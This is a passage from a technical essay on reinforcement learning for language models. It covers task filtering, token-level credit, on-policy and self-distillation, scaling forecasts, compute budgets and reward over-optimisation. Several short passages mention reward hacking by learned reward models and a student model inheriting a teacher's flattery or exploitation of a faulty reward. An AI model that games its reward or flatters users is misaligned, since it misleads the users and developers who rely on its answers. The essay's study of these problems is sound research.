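If the available tasks are too hard, the developer can first improve the policy with supervised training on similar material. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 10% would cut the share of wasted groups from 85% to 19%.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how much pretraining a model needs before it can learn from its own outputs. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies at intervals. They then trained each copy on mathematics problems with GRPO, supervised fine-tuning, or both in sequence. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised the success rate on GSM8K's school problems from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, GRPO alone matched the two methods in sequence on single attempts, although GRPO used no written solutions.

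*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a blog version of the work, reports that the earliest successes, with copies trained on between 4 and 10 billion tokens, depended on the random seed, and that the GSM8K figures for those copies are the best of four runs. In failed runs, the training reward looked the same as in successful ones, but the model did not improve on new problems. On MATH, a harder test, GRPO added 5 to 10 points but never caught up with supervised fine-tuning.

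On MATH, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining made its gain from reinforcement learning much larger, and GRPO then matched supervised fine-tuning. Using a model with four times as many parameters raised the starting score but did not increase the gain. A developer can also check whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning before training it, because the starting model's pass@$k$ predicted how well it would do after training.

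Sampling more attempts per question is a poor substitute for preparation. The blog compares groups of 5 and 64 attempts, including on questions that the starting model solved at most 8 times in 64. Both group sizes ended at similar accuracy, but groups of 5 used less computation early on. A possible reason, based on the formula for wasted groups, is that a thousand attempts at a 1% pass rate produce about 7 mixed groups of 64 but about 10 mixed groups of 5.

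Bansal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the narrowing Yue and colleagues observed is a side effect of the fine-tuning that came first. This conclusion seems too strong, because their small model had far more left to learn than Yue and colleagues' models, and they tested only 32 attempts per problem, while Yue and colleagues tested up to 256.

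Developers can also combine the two objectives. Bansal and colleagues did this by averaging two updates at every step, one from the policy's own attempts and one from demonstrations. This gave the best pass@32 of any recipe with one demonstration per problem, and it avoided the loss of 5 to 8 points on other subjects that came with supervised fine-tuning. However, pass@1 was lower than with either method alone, so the combination suits somebody who can sample many answers and check them better than it suits a chatbot that gives each patient one reply.

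Jiang and colleagues describe other combinations, such as fine-tuning only on the hardest questions or starting an attempt partway through a demonstrated solution. A policy that gets each step of a five-step problem right 20% of the time would solve the whole problem once in about 3,000 attempts, but once in 25 if given the first three steps. However, Bansal and colleagues cite a warning that several combined methods looked good only when compared with badly run baselines, and that ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning can match or beat these methods.

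Agents can prepare for reinforcement learning by training on their own behaviour. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), agents tried actions and trained, without any reward, on what happened next or on written reflections about their choices. After the same reinforcement learning, they did better on all three benchmarks than agents prepared by imitation alone.

### Crediting parts of an attempt

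GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same weight. PPO can credit tokens separately, using the change in its value model's prediction, $V$, from one token to the next:

$$A_t = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t}).$$

At the last token, the actual reward replaces the prediction. This is the simplest version, and PPO usually blends it with longer-range estimates. Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 0.25 for an answer to the warfarin question. The policy writes "Yes", the prediction drops to 0.05, and the rest of the reply recommends ibuprofen and earns 0. "Yes" gets a weight of −0.20, and the remaining tokens' weights add up to −0.05, for a total of −0.25. Under a plain baseline, every token would have received −0.25.

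The scheme depends on the value model's predictions, and the value model has to learn from the same scarce results as the policy. Its predictions can be wrong in long reasoning, where the policy may correct an early mistake a thousand tokens later.

A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning directly. DeepSeek's R1 report (2025) lists this approach among its unsuccessful experiments and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to separate. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, since labels from models were not good enough and labels from people do not scale. Third, a learned scorer is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

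Later work has had some success with a more modest use of the same idea. ESPO, from Gholipour and colleagues, uses a value model to decide when to abandon an attempt that is going badly. It generated over 20% fewer tokens and improved accuracy. ESPO scored 46.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 42.4% when the same share of attempts was stopped at random, so the value model's predictions were informative. About 2.7% of the time, ESPO stopped an attempt that would have succeeded. The approach suits mathematics better than agent tasks, where a late action may decide the result.

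Each token's credit can be measured properly, but this takes a huge amount of computation. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues at Apple (2026) restarted attempts from many points and counted how often each possible next token led to a right answer, which took 45,000 to 200,000 extra attempts per question. They used the results to evaluate a source of token-by-token credit that needs less computation, a second model that can already do the task.

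### A teacher that grades every token

In ordinary distillation, a student model imitates answers that a teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher reads it, which gives the teacher's probability for every token. The weight on each token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student begins its reply to the warfarin patient with "Yes", giving that word a probability of 0.5 when the teacher gives it 0.01, the weight is $\ln(0.01/0.5) = -3.9$. The words that follow may get almost no penalty, because after "Yes" even a good teacher gives a high probability to something like "ibuprofen is fine". In an example from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a student treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's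 probabilities penalise the phrases that start the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because it is predictable from those phrases.

Alibaba's Qwen3 developers made the best-known measurement, starting with an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from a teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines reproduced the distillation approach and went from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. They estimated that reaching the same score by training on more of the teacher's written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation.

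Distillation saves compute because it needs fewer attempts, and often shorter ones, since the teacher can grade an unfinished answer. It doesn't use less compute per token. If the teacher is four times as large as the student, reading an answer takes $8N$ FLOP per token, where $N$ is the student's size, which doubles what GRPO uses with a checkable reward. Distillation can also reuse prompts. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem, and the student's AIME score came close to the teacher's.

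The 1,800 GPU-hours exclude the computation needed to produce the teacher. Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the model it had started from. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, with 50 to 100 times less computation. This saves nothing for a single model, because the reinforcement learning run has to come first, but ten comparable students would take the computation of 1.2 runs instead of ten if each distillation took a fiftieth of a run. Thinking Machines explains that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to searching for a good strategy, and that teaching a known strategy takes little.

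That explains the appeal to companies that train models of many sizes or merge specialist models into one. A developer without a teacher may be able to use an open model that somebody else paid to train, but this doesn't help with tasks that no available model can do.

Researchers are trying to lower the remaining cost too:

- *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reuses the attempts from the teacher's own reinforcement learning. They already carry rewards, so the student can imitate the successes or learn from pairs of successes and failures, and nobody has to pay the teacher to write new answers.
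- Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, have the teacher read only a selection of attempts. They choose prompts on which the student both succeeds and fails, and then the failures that diverge most from a success. Both choices helped in tests where the teacher read 5% of the usual amount.
- *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) cuts attempts off at random points. If only a quarter of attempts reach a given position, the tokens there count four times as much, which keeps the average update the same.

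### When a good teacher gives bad grades

A more capable teacher isn't always a better one. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest teacher tested, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, failed to improve the student. Teachers tended to help when their grades distinguished the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. A teacher that reasons in a very different style from the student may give low grades to everything the student writes.

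Armandpour and colleagues measured how noisy the grades can be by comparing each token's distillation update with the ideal update on a scale from −1 to 1, using students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The average agreement was 0.03 to 0.06 on failed attempts and about 0.01 on successful ones. Many disagreements between teacher and student were about wording, such as "therefore" or "so". Distillation still works, presumably because the useful part of each update adds up over many tokens while the rest tends to cancel. Since agreement was higher on failed attempts, it is probably better to use the teacher on those. No single choice of teacher was best for every student and task.

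The teacher also can't easily introduce anything new, because it scores only what the student generates. Thinking Machines therefore started from a student already trained on 400,000 written solutions.

Researchers at SIA-Lab, a joint laboratory of Tsinghua and ByteDance, found a way for a model to learn from a weaker teacher. They first ran reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where each attempt takes little compute. Ordinary distillation from the resulting model lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score from 56.7 to about 50. The student improved when they passed on only what the training had changed, which they measured by comparing the small model's token probabilities before and after. If this holds up at larger scale, a developer could run the compute-heavy search on a small model and transfer what it learned to a large one.

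### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation needs no second model. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduces a method called SDPO, in which the policy attempts a task and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message from a failed program. The same policy then rereads its attempt with the feedback in front of it, and the weight on each token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

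Training makes tokens that look like mistakes in hindsight less likely. The model rereads an attempt much faster than it writes one, so each step takes only a little longer than with GRPO. On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 41.2% with GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

The gain comes partly from the content of the feedback and partly from weighting each token separately. SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the token weights into one number per attempt, and it did better with separate weights. The method also works when the environment returns only pass or fail, because a successful attempt can serve as feedback for the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, this version averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%, with answers less than a third as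 long, although GRPO was ahead on biology after five hours of training.

The knowledge here comes from the test program or the policy's own successes, combined with the policy's ability to understand its mistakes. Weak models lack that ability. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its advantage grew with model size. Training became unstable when the teacher changed as fast as the student, so the researchers had to slow the teacher down.

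*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that self-distillation of this kind can settle on a suboptimal policy, because an update need not raise the average reward. It proposes a different loss to fix this. One danger is that a model shown the right answer doesn't need to double-check its work, so a student that copies its confidence will stop checking even when it should continue.

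Feedback can also be a written critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the policy revise its answer after reading a critique, then trains it to give the improved answer on the first attempt. A critique of the warfarin reply might be "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin; send the patient to a pharmacist." That contains far more information than a reward of zero, but writing it requires a critic with that knowledge. In *MulFeRL* (2026), the critic is GPT-4o, so part of what the policy learns is knowledge that OpenAI paid to put into GPT-4o.

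### Which methods work with human feedback

| Method | Needs a checkable answer? | With human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering tasks by pass rate | No, but it needs a pass mark | A threshold on a judge's or reward model's score can stand in for passing |
| Preparatory supervised training | No | Already standard in RLHF |
| Value model | No | Works with any reward; InstructGPT used one |
| Step-by-step reward model | No, but somebody must be able to judge each step | Of little use for short replies |
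| On-policy distillation | No | Works if a well-behaved teacher exists |
| Self-distillation | Usually | Possible with written critiques, but less tested |

Filtering needs the most adjustment. For open-ended data analysis, *VeriGraph* (2026), for example, counts an attempt as a pass when an AI judge's rubric score is high enough, and keeps tasks with a pass rate between 10% and 80%. Without a threshold, wasted groups are easy to miss, because a reward model rarely gives two replies exactly the same score. Four equally good replies might score 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the first and last replies get weights of +1.41 and −1.41, and the policy learns from what is probably noise. A developer using a reward model should drop groups whose scores differ by less than the model's typical error.

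On-policy distillation is the most promising of these methods for alignment, because a teacher's probabilities reflect its tone and caution as well as its mathematical ability. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a mixture of company documents and chats, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original model raised the score to 83% without a task reward, and the model kept its new knowledge. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a student learned its teacher's brief style of reasoning, also without a task reward.

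Thinking Machines call this training signal "unhackable" because the student can score well only through behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. But if the teacher learned to flatter users or exploit a faulty reward, the student will learn that too. Distillation makes it cheaper to copy the results of human feedback, but the original judgements still have to be good.

Critiques are the natural next kind of human feedback to collect, and self-distillation offers a way to train on them. Most of the feedback for SDPO came from programs and the critiques for MulFeRL came from GPT-4o, so we don't know how much human critiques would save. Writing a critique takes longer than choosing between two answers. If it takes five times as long, the policy has to learn as much from one critique as from five comparisons to make up for the extra time.

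## Forecasting what more reinforcement learning will buy

Even when a training run wastes few attempts, the developer has to decide how long it should last. Early results can help, because progress in reinforcement learning tends to follow a regular curve. But almost all the published curves come from mathematics, code or chess, where rewards are checkable, so developers have much less evidence for forecasting runs that use human feedback.

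### An S-curve instead of a power law

Developers have long forecast pretraining by its loss, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Loss falls with computation $C$ roughly as a power law:

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because no model can predict text perfectly, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computation removes 11% of the loss above $E$, whether from $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP or from $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$.

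A pass rate can't improve like this for long, because it stops at 100% and often well before. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding a curve that fits. They tried power laws, but an S-curve was more stable:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

- $R_C$ is the pass rate after spending $C$ on reinforcement learning, measured on problems kept out of training.
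- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited computation.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs around that midpoint.

The table shows this calculation for two invented recipes. Both start at 20% and have $B = 2$. The first has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000.

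| Budget (GPU-hours) | High ceiling, slow | Low ceiling, fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% | 35% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 48% |
| 16,000 | 59% | 50% |

With the slow recipe, the first 3,000 extra GPU-hours add 24 points and the next 12,000 add 7. A developer who compared the recipes at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast one, which is the right choice only if the compute budget is small. Khatri and colleagues saw the same reversal in real runs, where small batches, for example, performed better early on and then fell behind.

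They tested the forecasts on an 8-billion-parameter model and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates. They fitted the formula to the first half of a run, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where the curve is erratic, and then let the run continue. The later points landed close to the fitted curve, both in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours and in one of 100,000. A larger model followed its curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within about 2 points of each other.

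This test is less demanding than it sounds, because a doubling late in a run changes little. On the slow recipe above, the pass rate rises from 57.6% at 8,000 GPU-hours to 59.4% at 16,000, so a forecast of no change would also have been within 2 points. More usefully, the fits could rank recipes. Khatri and colleagues ran several published recipes beyond the range they had fitted, and the stable ones followed their fitted curves. An unstable recipe has no ceiling to forecast, and in Song and colleagues' experiments a run could improve for hundreds of updates before it collapsed.

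The formula also holds only for a fixed model and set of tasks. In this study, more computation meant more passes over the same problems, so $A$ is the ceiling for that model on that data. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) notes that the study doesn't cover other data or the choice of base model, and adds that simple fine-tuning on written reasoning already lets 8-billion-parameter models solve most open problem sets of this kind. Developers can use pretraining laws to decide how large a model to build, whereas the S-curve mostly helps them decide which algorithm to use for a long run.

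A rising pass rate on held-out problems does not guarantee improvement on other tasks. In runs with small batches, scores on other tests stagnated while the pass rate was still rising.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues started with an algorithm close to GRPO, without a KL penalty, and changed one thing at a time. Their experiments all used checkable rewards, mostly in mathematics.

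| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning computation |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Last layer computed in 32-bit precision | From 52% to 61% | Not the main effect |
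| CISPO or GSPO loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher | CISPO also somewhat faster |
| Dropping problems once the pass rate reaches 90% | Higher | Not the main effect |
| Updating the generator in the middle of answers | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of normalising GRPO's weights | About the same | About the same |
| More answers to fewer problems, same batch size | No clear effect | No clear effect |

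The PPO-style limit drops a token whose probability has already moved too far, while CISPO caps the token's importance weight and still uses it for training. GSPO applies importance weights to whole answers instead of single tokens. The 32-bit change targets the mismatch between the generating and training programs, which is largest in the model's last layer.

The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, hardly any single choice moved the ceiling, and most of the differences were in speed. Going back from CISPO to DAPO's loss lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, reaching 90% of the total gain would take about 16% more computation. The 32-bit layer, which had added 9 points at the start, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the full recipe,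 though it still helped the larger one.

Some of the low performance ceilings probably came from training on faulty probabilities, which makes a run level off early. Any of several fixes may be enough to let such a run keep improving. Model size and answer length look more like real limits, since they change what the policy can do. A developer with a small budget can reasonably ignore the ceiling and pick the fastest stable recipe.

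### Training longer or thinking longer

A reasoning model also does better if it writes more before answering, so a developer can improve its results by using more compute either during training or each time somebody uses the model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares how much compute each approach takes, using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers can be checked to assign rewards.

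In the o1 charts, the score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computation. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

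The figure is rounded up. A gain of 33 points per 100-fold increase gives 4,300. A longer curve covering o1 and o3 rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which gives 7,400. Both are far more than 100. For smaller steps, the rule is that ten times more reinforcement learning raises scores about as much as three times more thinking. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with o3 fits this, because o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

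The rule can help a developer choose between more training and more thinking. Suppose the developer has spent $r$ on reinforcement learning and expects to spend $d$ on running the model over its lifetime. Increasing training tenfold adds $9r$ to the cost, and tripling thinking adds $2d$, so more training is cheaper if $d$ is more than $4.5r$. After a 10,000-dollar training run, the developer would need to expect running costs above 45,000 dollars. A widely used product easily exceeds that threshold, but a research model may not.

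How much a tenfold increase adds to the total bill depends on where it starts. If reinforcement learning costs a fraction $s$ of what pretraining cost, then ten times more of it multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 + 10s}{1 + s}.$$

At $s = 0.01$ this is 1.09, which is almost free. When reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining it is 5.5, and the tenfold step after that costs a factor of 9.2. Ord, writing in November 2025, thought the leading companies were close to this point and that one or two more jumps would end the cheap gains. (A developer who starts from somebody else's open model pays nothing for pretraining, so for them ten times more reinforcement learning costs ten times as much from the outset.)

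Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to do better on tasks a model can already solve, but doubts Ord's estimate of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axis of the original chart, and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's, although at much lower computation than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's curve would reduce the estimate from 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of total costs.

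Thinking also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, while the cost fell by a factor of about three. A developer using the rule above should therefore lower $d$ for later years, which makes a long training run somewhat harder to justify.

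A separate objection concerns Ord's explanation. Ord connected the shallow slope to how few bits each episode returns. But if the score is $a + b\log_{10} C$ and every step of learning needs 10,000 times more computation, the score becomes

$$a + b\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10{,}000}\right) = (a - 4b) + b\log_{10} C.$$

The curve moves to the right and its slope stays at $b$. It flattens only if the inefficiency gets worse as training goes on.

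Longer answers could lower the slope. During the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, answers lengthened fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more computation allows only 10 times more attempts. That alone would halve the slope. Repetition could be another cause, since developers at first found it easier to add computation than new tasks, and models learn less from further passes over familiar problems. Developers can address both causes by limiting answer length or buying more tasks. Training on short replies, such as the one to the warfarin patient, should avoid the first problem, but it also has less to gain from longer thinking, and Ord's exchange rate is little guide to it.

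### Splitting a budget with pretraining

For a company that trains its own base model, every GPU-hour of reinforcement learning could have gone into pretraining. Shen and colleagues used their chess models to work out the best split. They ran reinforcement learning from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, and fitted one law to the results:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

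$R$ is the share of puzzles solved on a single attempt, $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computation spent on reinforcement learning. The function $f$ gives the score at a reference amount of computation, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the points gained with each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$.

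Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 that strengthened as reinforcement learning continued. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. For example, if one model scores 30% at the reference point and gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, while a better-pretrained model scores 40% and gains 8, then after one tenfold increase they score 35% and 48%, and the gap has widened from 10 points to 13.

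It was therefore a mistake to start reinforcement learning too early, but the best share of compute to give it grew with the compute budget. In runs of the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%. In the fitted law, it was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. These results are for solving a puzzle in one attempt. With 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of compute for the larger models.

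Poor returns don't by themselves justify a small share. Ord estimates, by chaining together several rough figures, that a boost worth 100 times more pretraining would take a million times more reinforcement learning. That is three times as many factors of ten, or a third of the slope. If both kinds of training give returns proportional to the logarithm of computation, and the returns simply add up, the best split is proportional to the slopes:

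$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{total}}} = \frac{b_{\text{RL}}}{b_{\text{RL}} + b_{\text{pre}}} = \frac{1}{1 + 3} = 25\%.$$

Even on Ord's pessimistic figures, then, a quarter of the training budget should go to reinforcement learning, because the first few tenfold increases in reinforcement learning use very little of that budget. This share is close to the chess result, but that may be a coincidence, since the two estimates have only logarithmic returns in common.

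I am wary of applying the 28% figure to a language model, and Shen and colleagues describe the fitted slope as a local trend.

 

The law is a straight-line approximation to the middle of an S-curve, and it failed on easy puzzles, where the stronger models were close to the top of the curve. The models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens and at most a billion parameters. The projections stop at $10^{21}$ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain frontier models in 2024.

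The shares also measure computation rather than time. If reinforcement learning performs half as many FLOP per GPU-hour as pretraining, as the midpoints of Denain and Wu's assumed ranges imply, then 28% of the FLOP takes about 44% of the GPU-hours.

Shen and colleagues checked part of the law on text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and ran reinforcement learning from 14 points during pretraining. Lower loss again predicted a higher score, and more pretraining predicted a faster rise in the score. Because they used only one model size, the results support these two relationships but not the 20% to 28% split. The experiment also used checkable answers, and the study did not test whether a better-pretrained model becomes honest or tactful faster.

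### What developers have disclosed

Few companies publish how much of their computation goes to reinforcement learning. The table lists three cases where the figure is stated or shown in a chart, along with the result of the cost formula for each.

| Model | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Ten times more would multiply the total by |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022), human feedback | 1.6% | 1.15 |
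| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025), checkable rewards | 3.75% | 1.33 |
| Grok 4 (2025), mostly reasoning | About 100% | 5.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues reported the first figure themselves. Khatri and colleagues take the second from DeepSeek's report, which counts GPU-hours, so the share of arithmetic was probably smaller. The third is the least reliable, because Ord read it off a bar chart in a launch video by xAI, the company that makes Grok. OpenAI has disclosed only a ratio, a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3.

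Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, used more computation to train its Composer 1.5 model after pretraining than went into pretraining the base model. That total may include supervised fine-tuning. The SemiAnalysis figure of 55% for Anthropic and OpenAI is an outside estimate and also covers all training after pretraining.

Anthropic released new figures on training computation in December 2026, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning took a tenth of the total or most of it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. This supports Epoch AI's reply to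 Ord, since ability kept rising quickly without the enormous increases in computation that a fixed curve would have required.

The figures came out during an argument about how to slow AI development. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree not to exceed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds.

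*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and scores 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to put more into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with their own rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

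The scores overstate the effect of training alone. Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, and score 133 and 140. Ord examined this step and found that most of the improvement came from the newer model's much longer reasoning, which used about 30 times as many tokens, though reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning useful. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also notes that the index results come from different evaluation set-ups.

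Kaplan's point about incentives holds despite these doubts, because it requires only that reinforcement learning can make a model more capable while its loss stays fixed. Pachocki had anticipated this point. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that the original proposal lists advances outside pretraining among its weaknesses. They still think a limit on loss would do some good, preferably alongside other measures.

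### Returns to human feedback

With human feedback, a developer can add more computation or more judgements, and performance improves at a different rate with each. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that more preference data helped only a little, and that sampling more answers per prompt helped at first but soon stopped helping.

Later experiments suggest that the choice of comparisons matters more than their number. Melikidze and colleagues trained better policies on a few well-chosen pairs than on many random ones, and Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving came partly from fresher pairs. Hou and colleagues' weak returns may therefore be partly due to stale or uninformative pairs. But both later studies used preferences from AI judges or simulated labellers, so the returns to human judgements at this scale remain uncertain.

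A developer can estimate the label curve from comparisons already paid for, by training on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of them. Asghari and colleagues' formula for the win rate, $1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$, is a reasonable one to fit. Suppose the fit gives $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.1$, and each of the $n$ comparisons costs a dollar:

| Comparisons | Cost | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
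| 10,000 | $10,000 | 60% |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 75% |

Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining losses, so the last one gains 6 or 7 points and costs $900,000. If the curve looks this flat, the developer should try fresher pairs or better instructions for labellers before ordering more labels of the same kind. The forecast is less reliable when labelling and training alternate, because a smaller set of labels would have produced a different policy and therefore different pairs.

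The computation curve is harder to forecast, and evidence from checkable rewards may be misleading. Khatri and colleagues' formula can only rise towards a ceiling, but under a learned reward the answers may improve and then get worse, as they did in Tang and colleagues' experiments. An S-curve fitted to the reward model's scores could miss this decline. The ceiling also depends on the labels, because more computation adds nothing to what a fixed reward model has learned from them.

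Training recipes may not transfer between mathematics and chat either. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat training needed newly generated answers more often than their mathematics training did. Long answers raised the best performance that training could reach in mathematics, but in chat they may seem better only because the reward model favours length.

The safest curve to extrapolate is one of win rates measured by people, who compare answers from successive versions of the policy with those of a fixed reference model. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 2,500 comparisons. At a dollar per comparison, measuring ten versions that precisely would cost $25,000, whereas the small training run costed earlier used at most $52 of computation. For a run of that size, it is cheaper to train to the end, keep the intermediate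 versions, and pay people to compare only a few of them.

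## Checking that a higher reward still means better behaviour

Saving labels or GPU-hours makes alignment cheaper only while a higher reward still means better behaviour. With a learned reward, the answers eventually get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. For example, a model can drift towards long, confident replies, whether or not they are correct. A method that raises the reward twice as fast also reaches the reward's mistakes in half the time.

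### The first measurements

People would have to make a very large number of comparisons to measure over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs, and then trained a policy against each with PPO. They could then track both the small model's score, which the policy was trained to raise, and the gold model's score, which stood in for true quality.

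True quality rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much quality the policy gains as it moves away from the start, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model stops being a good guide. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

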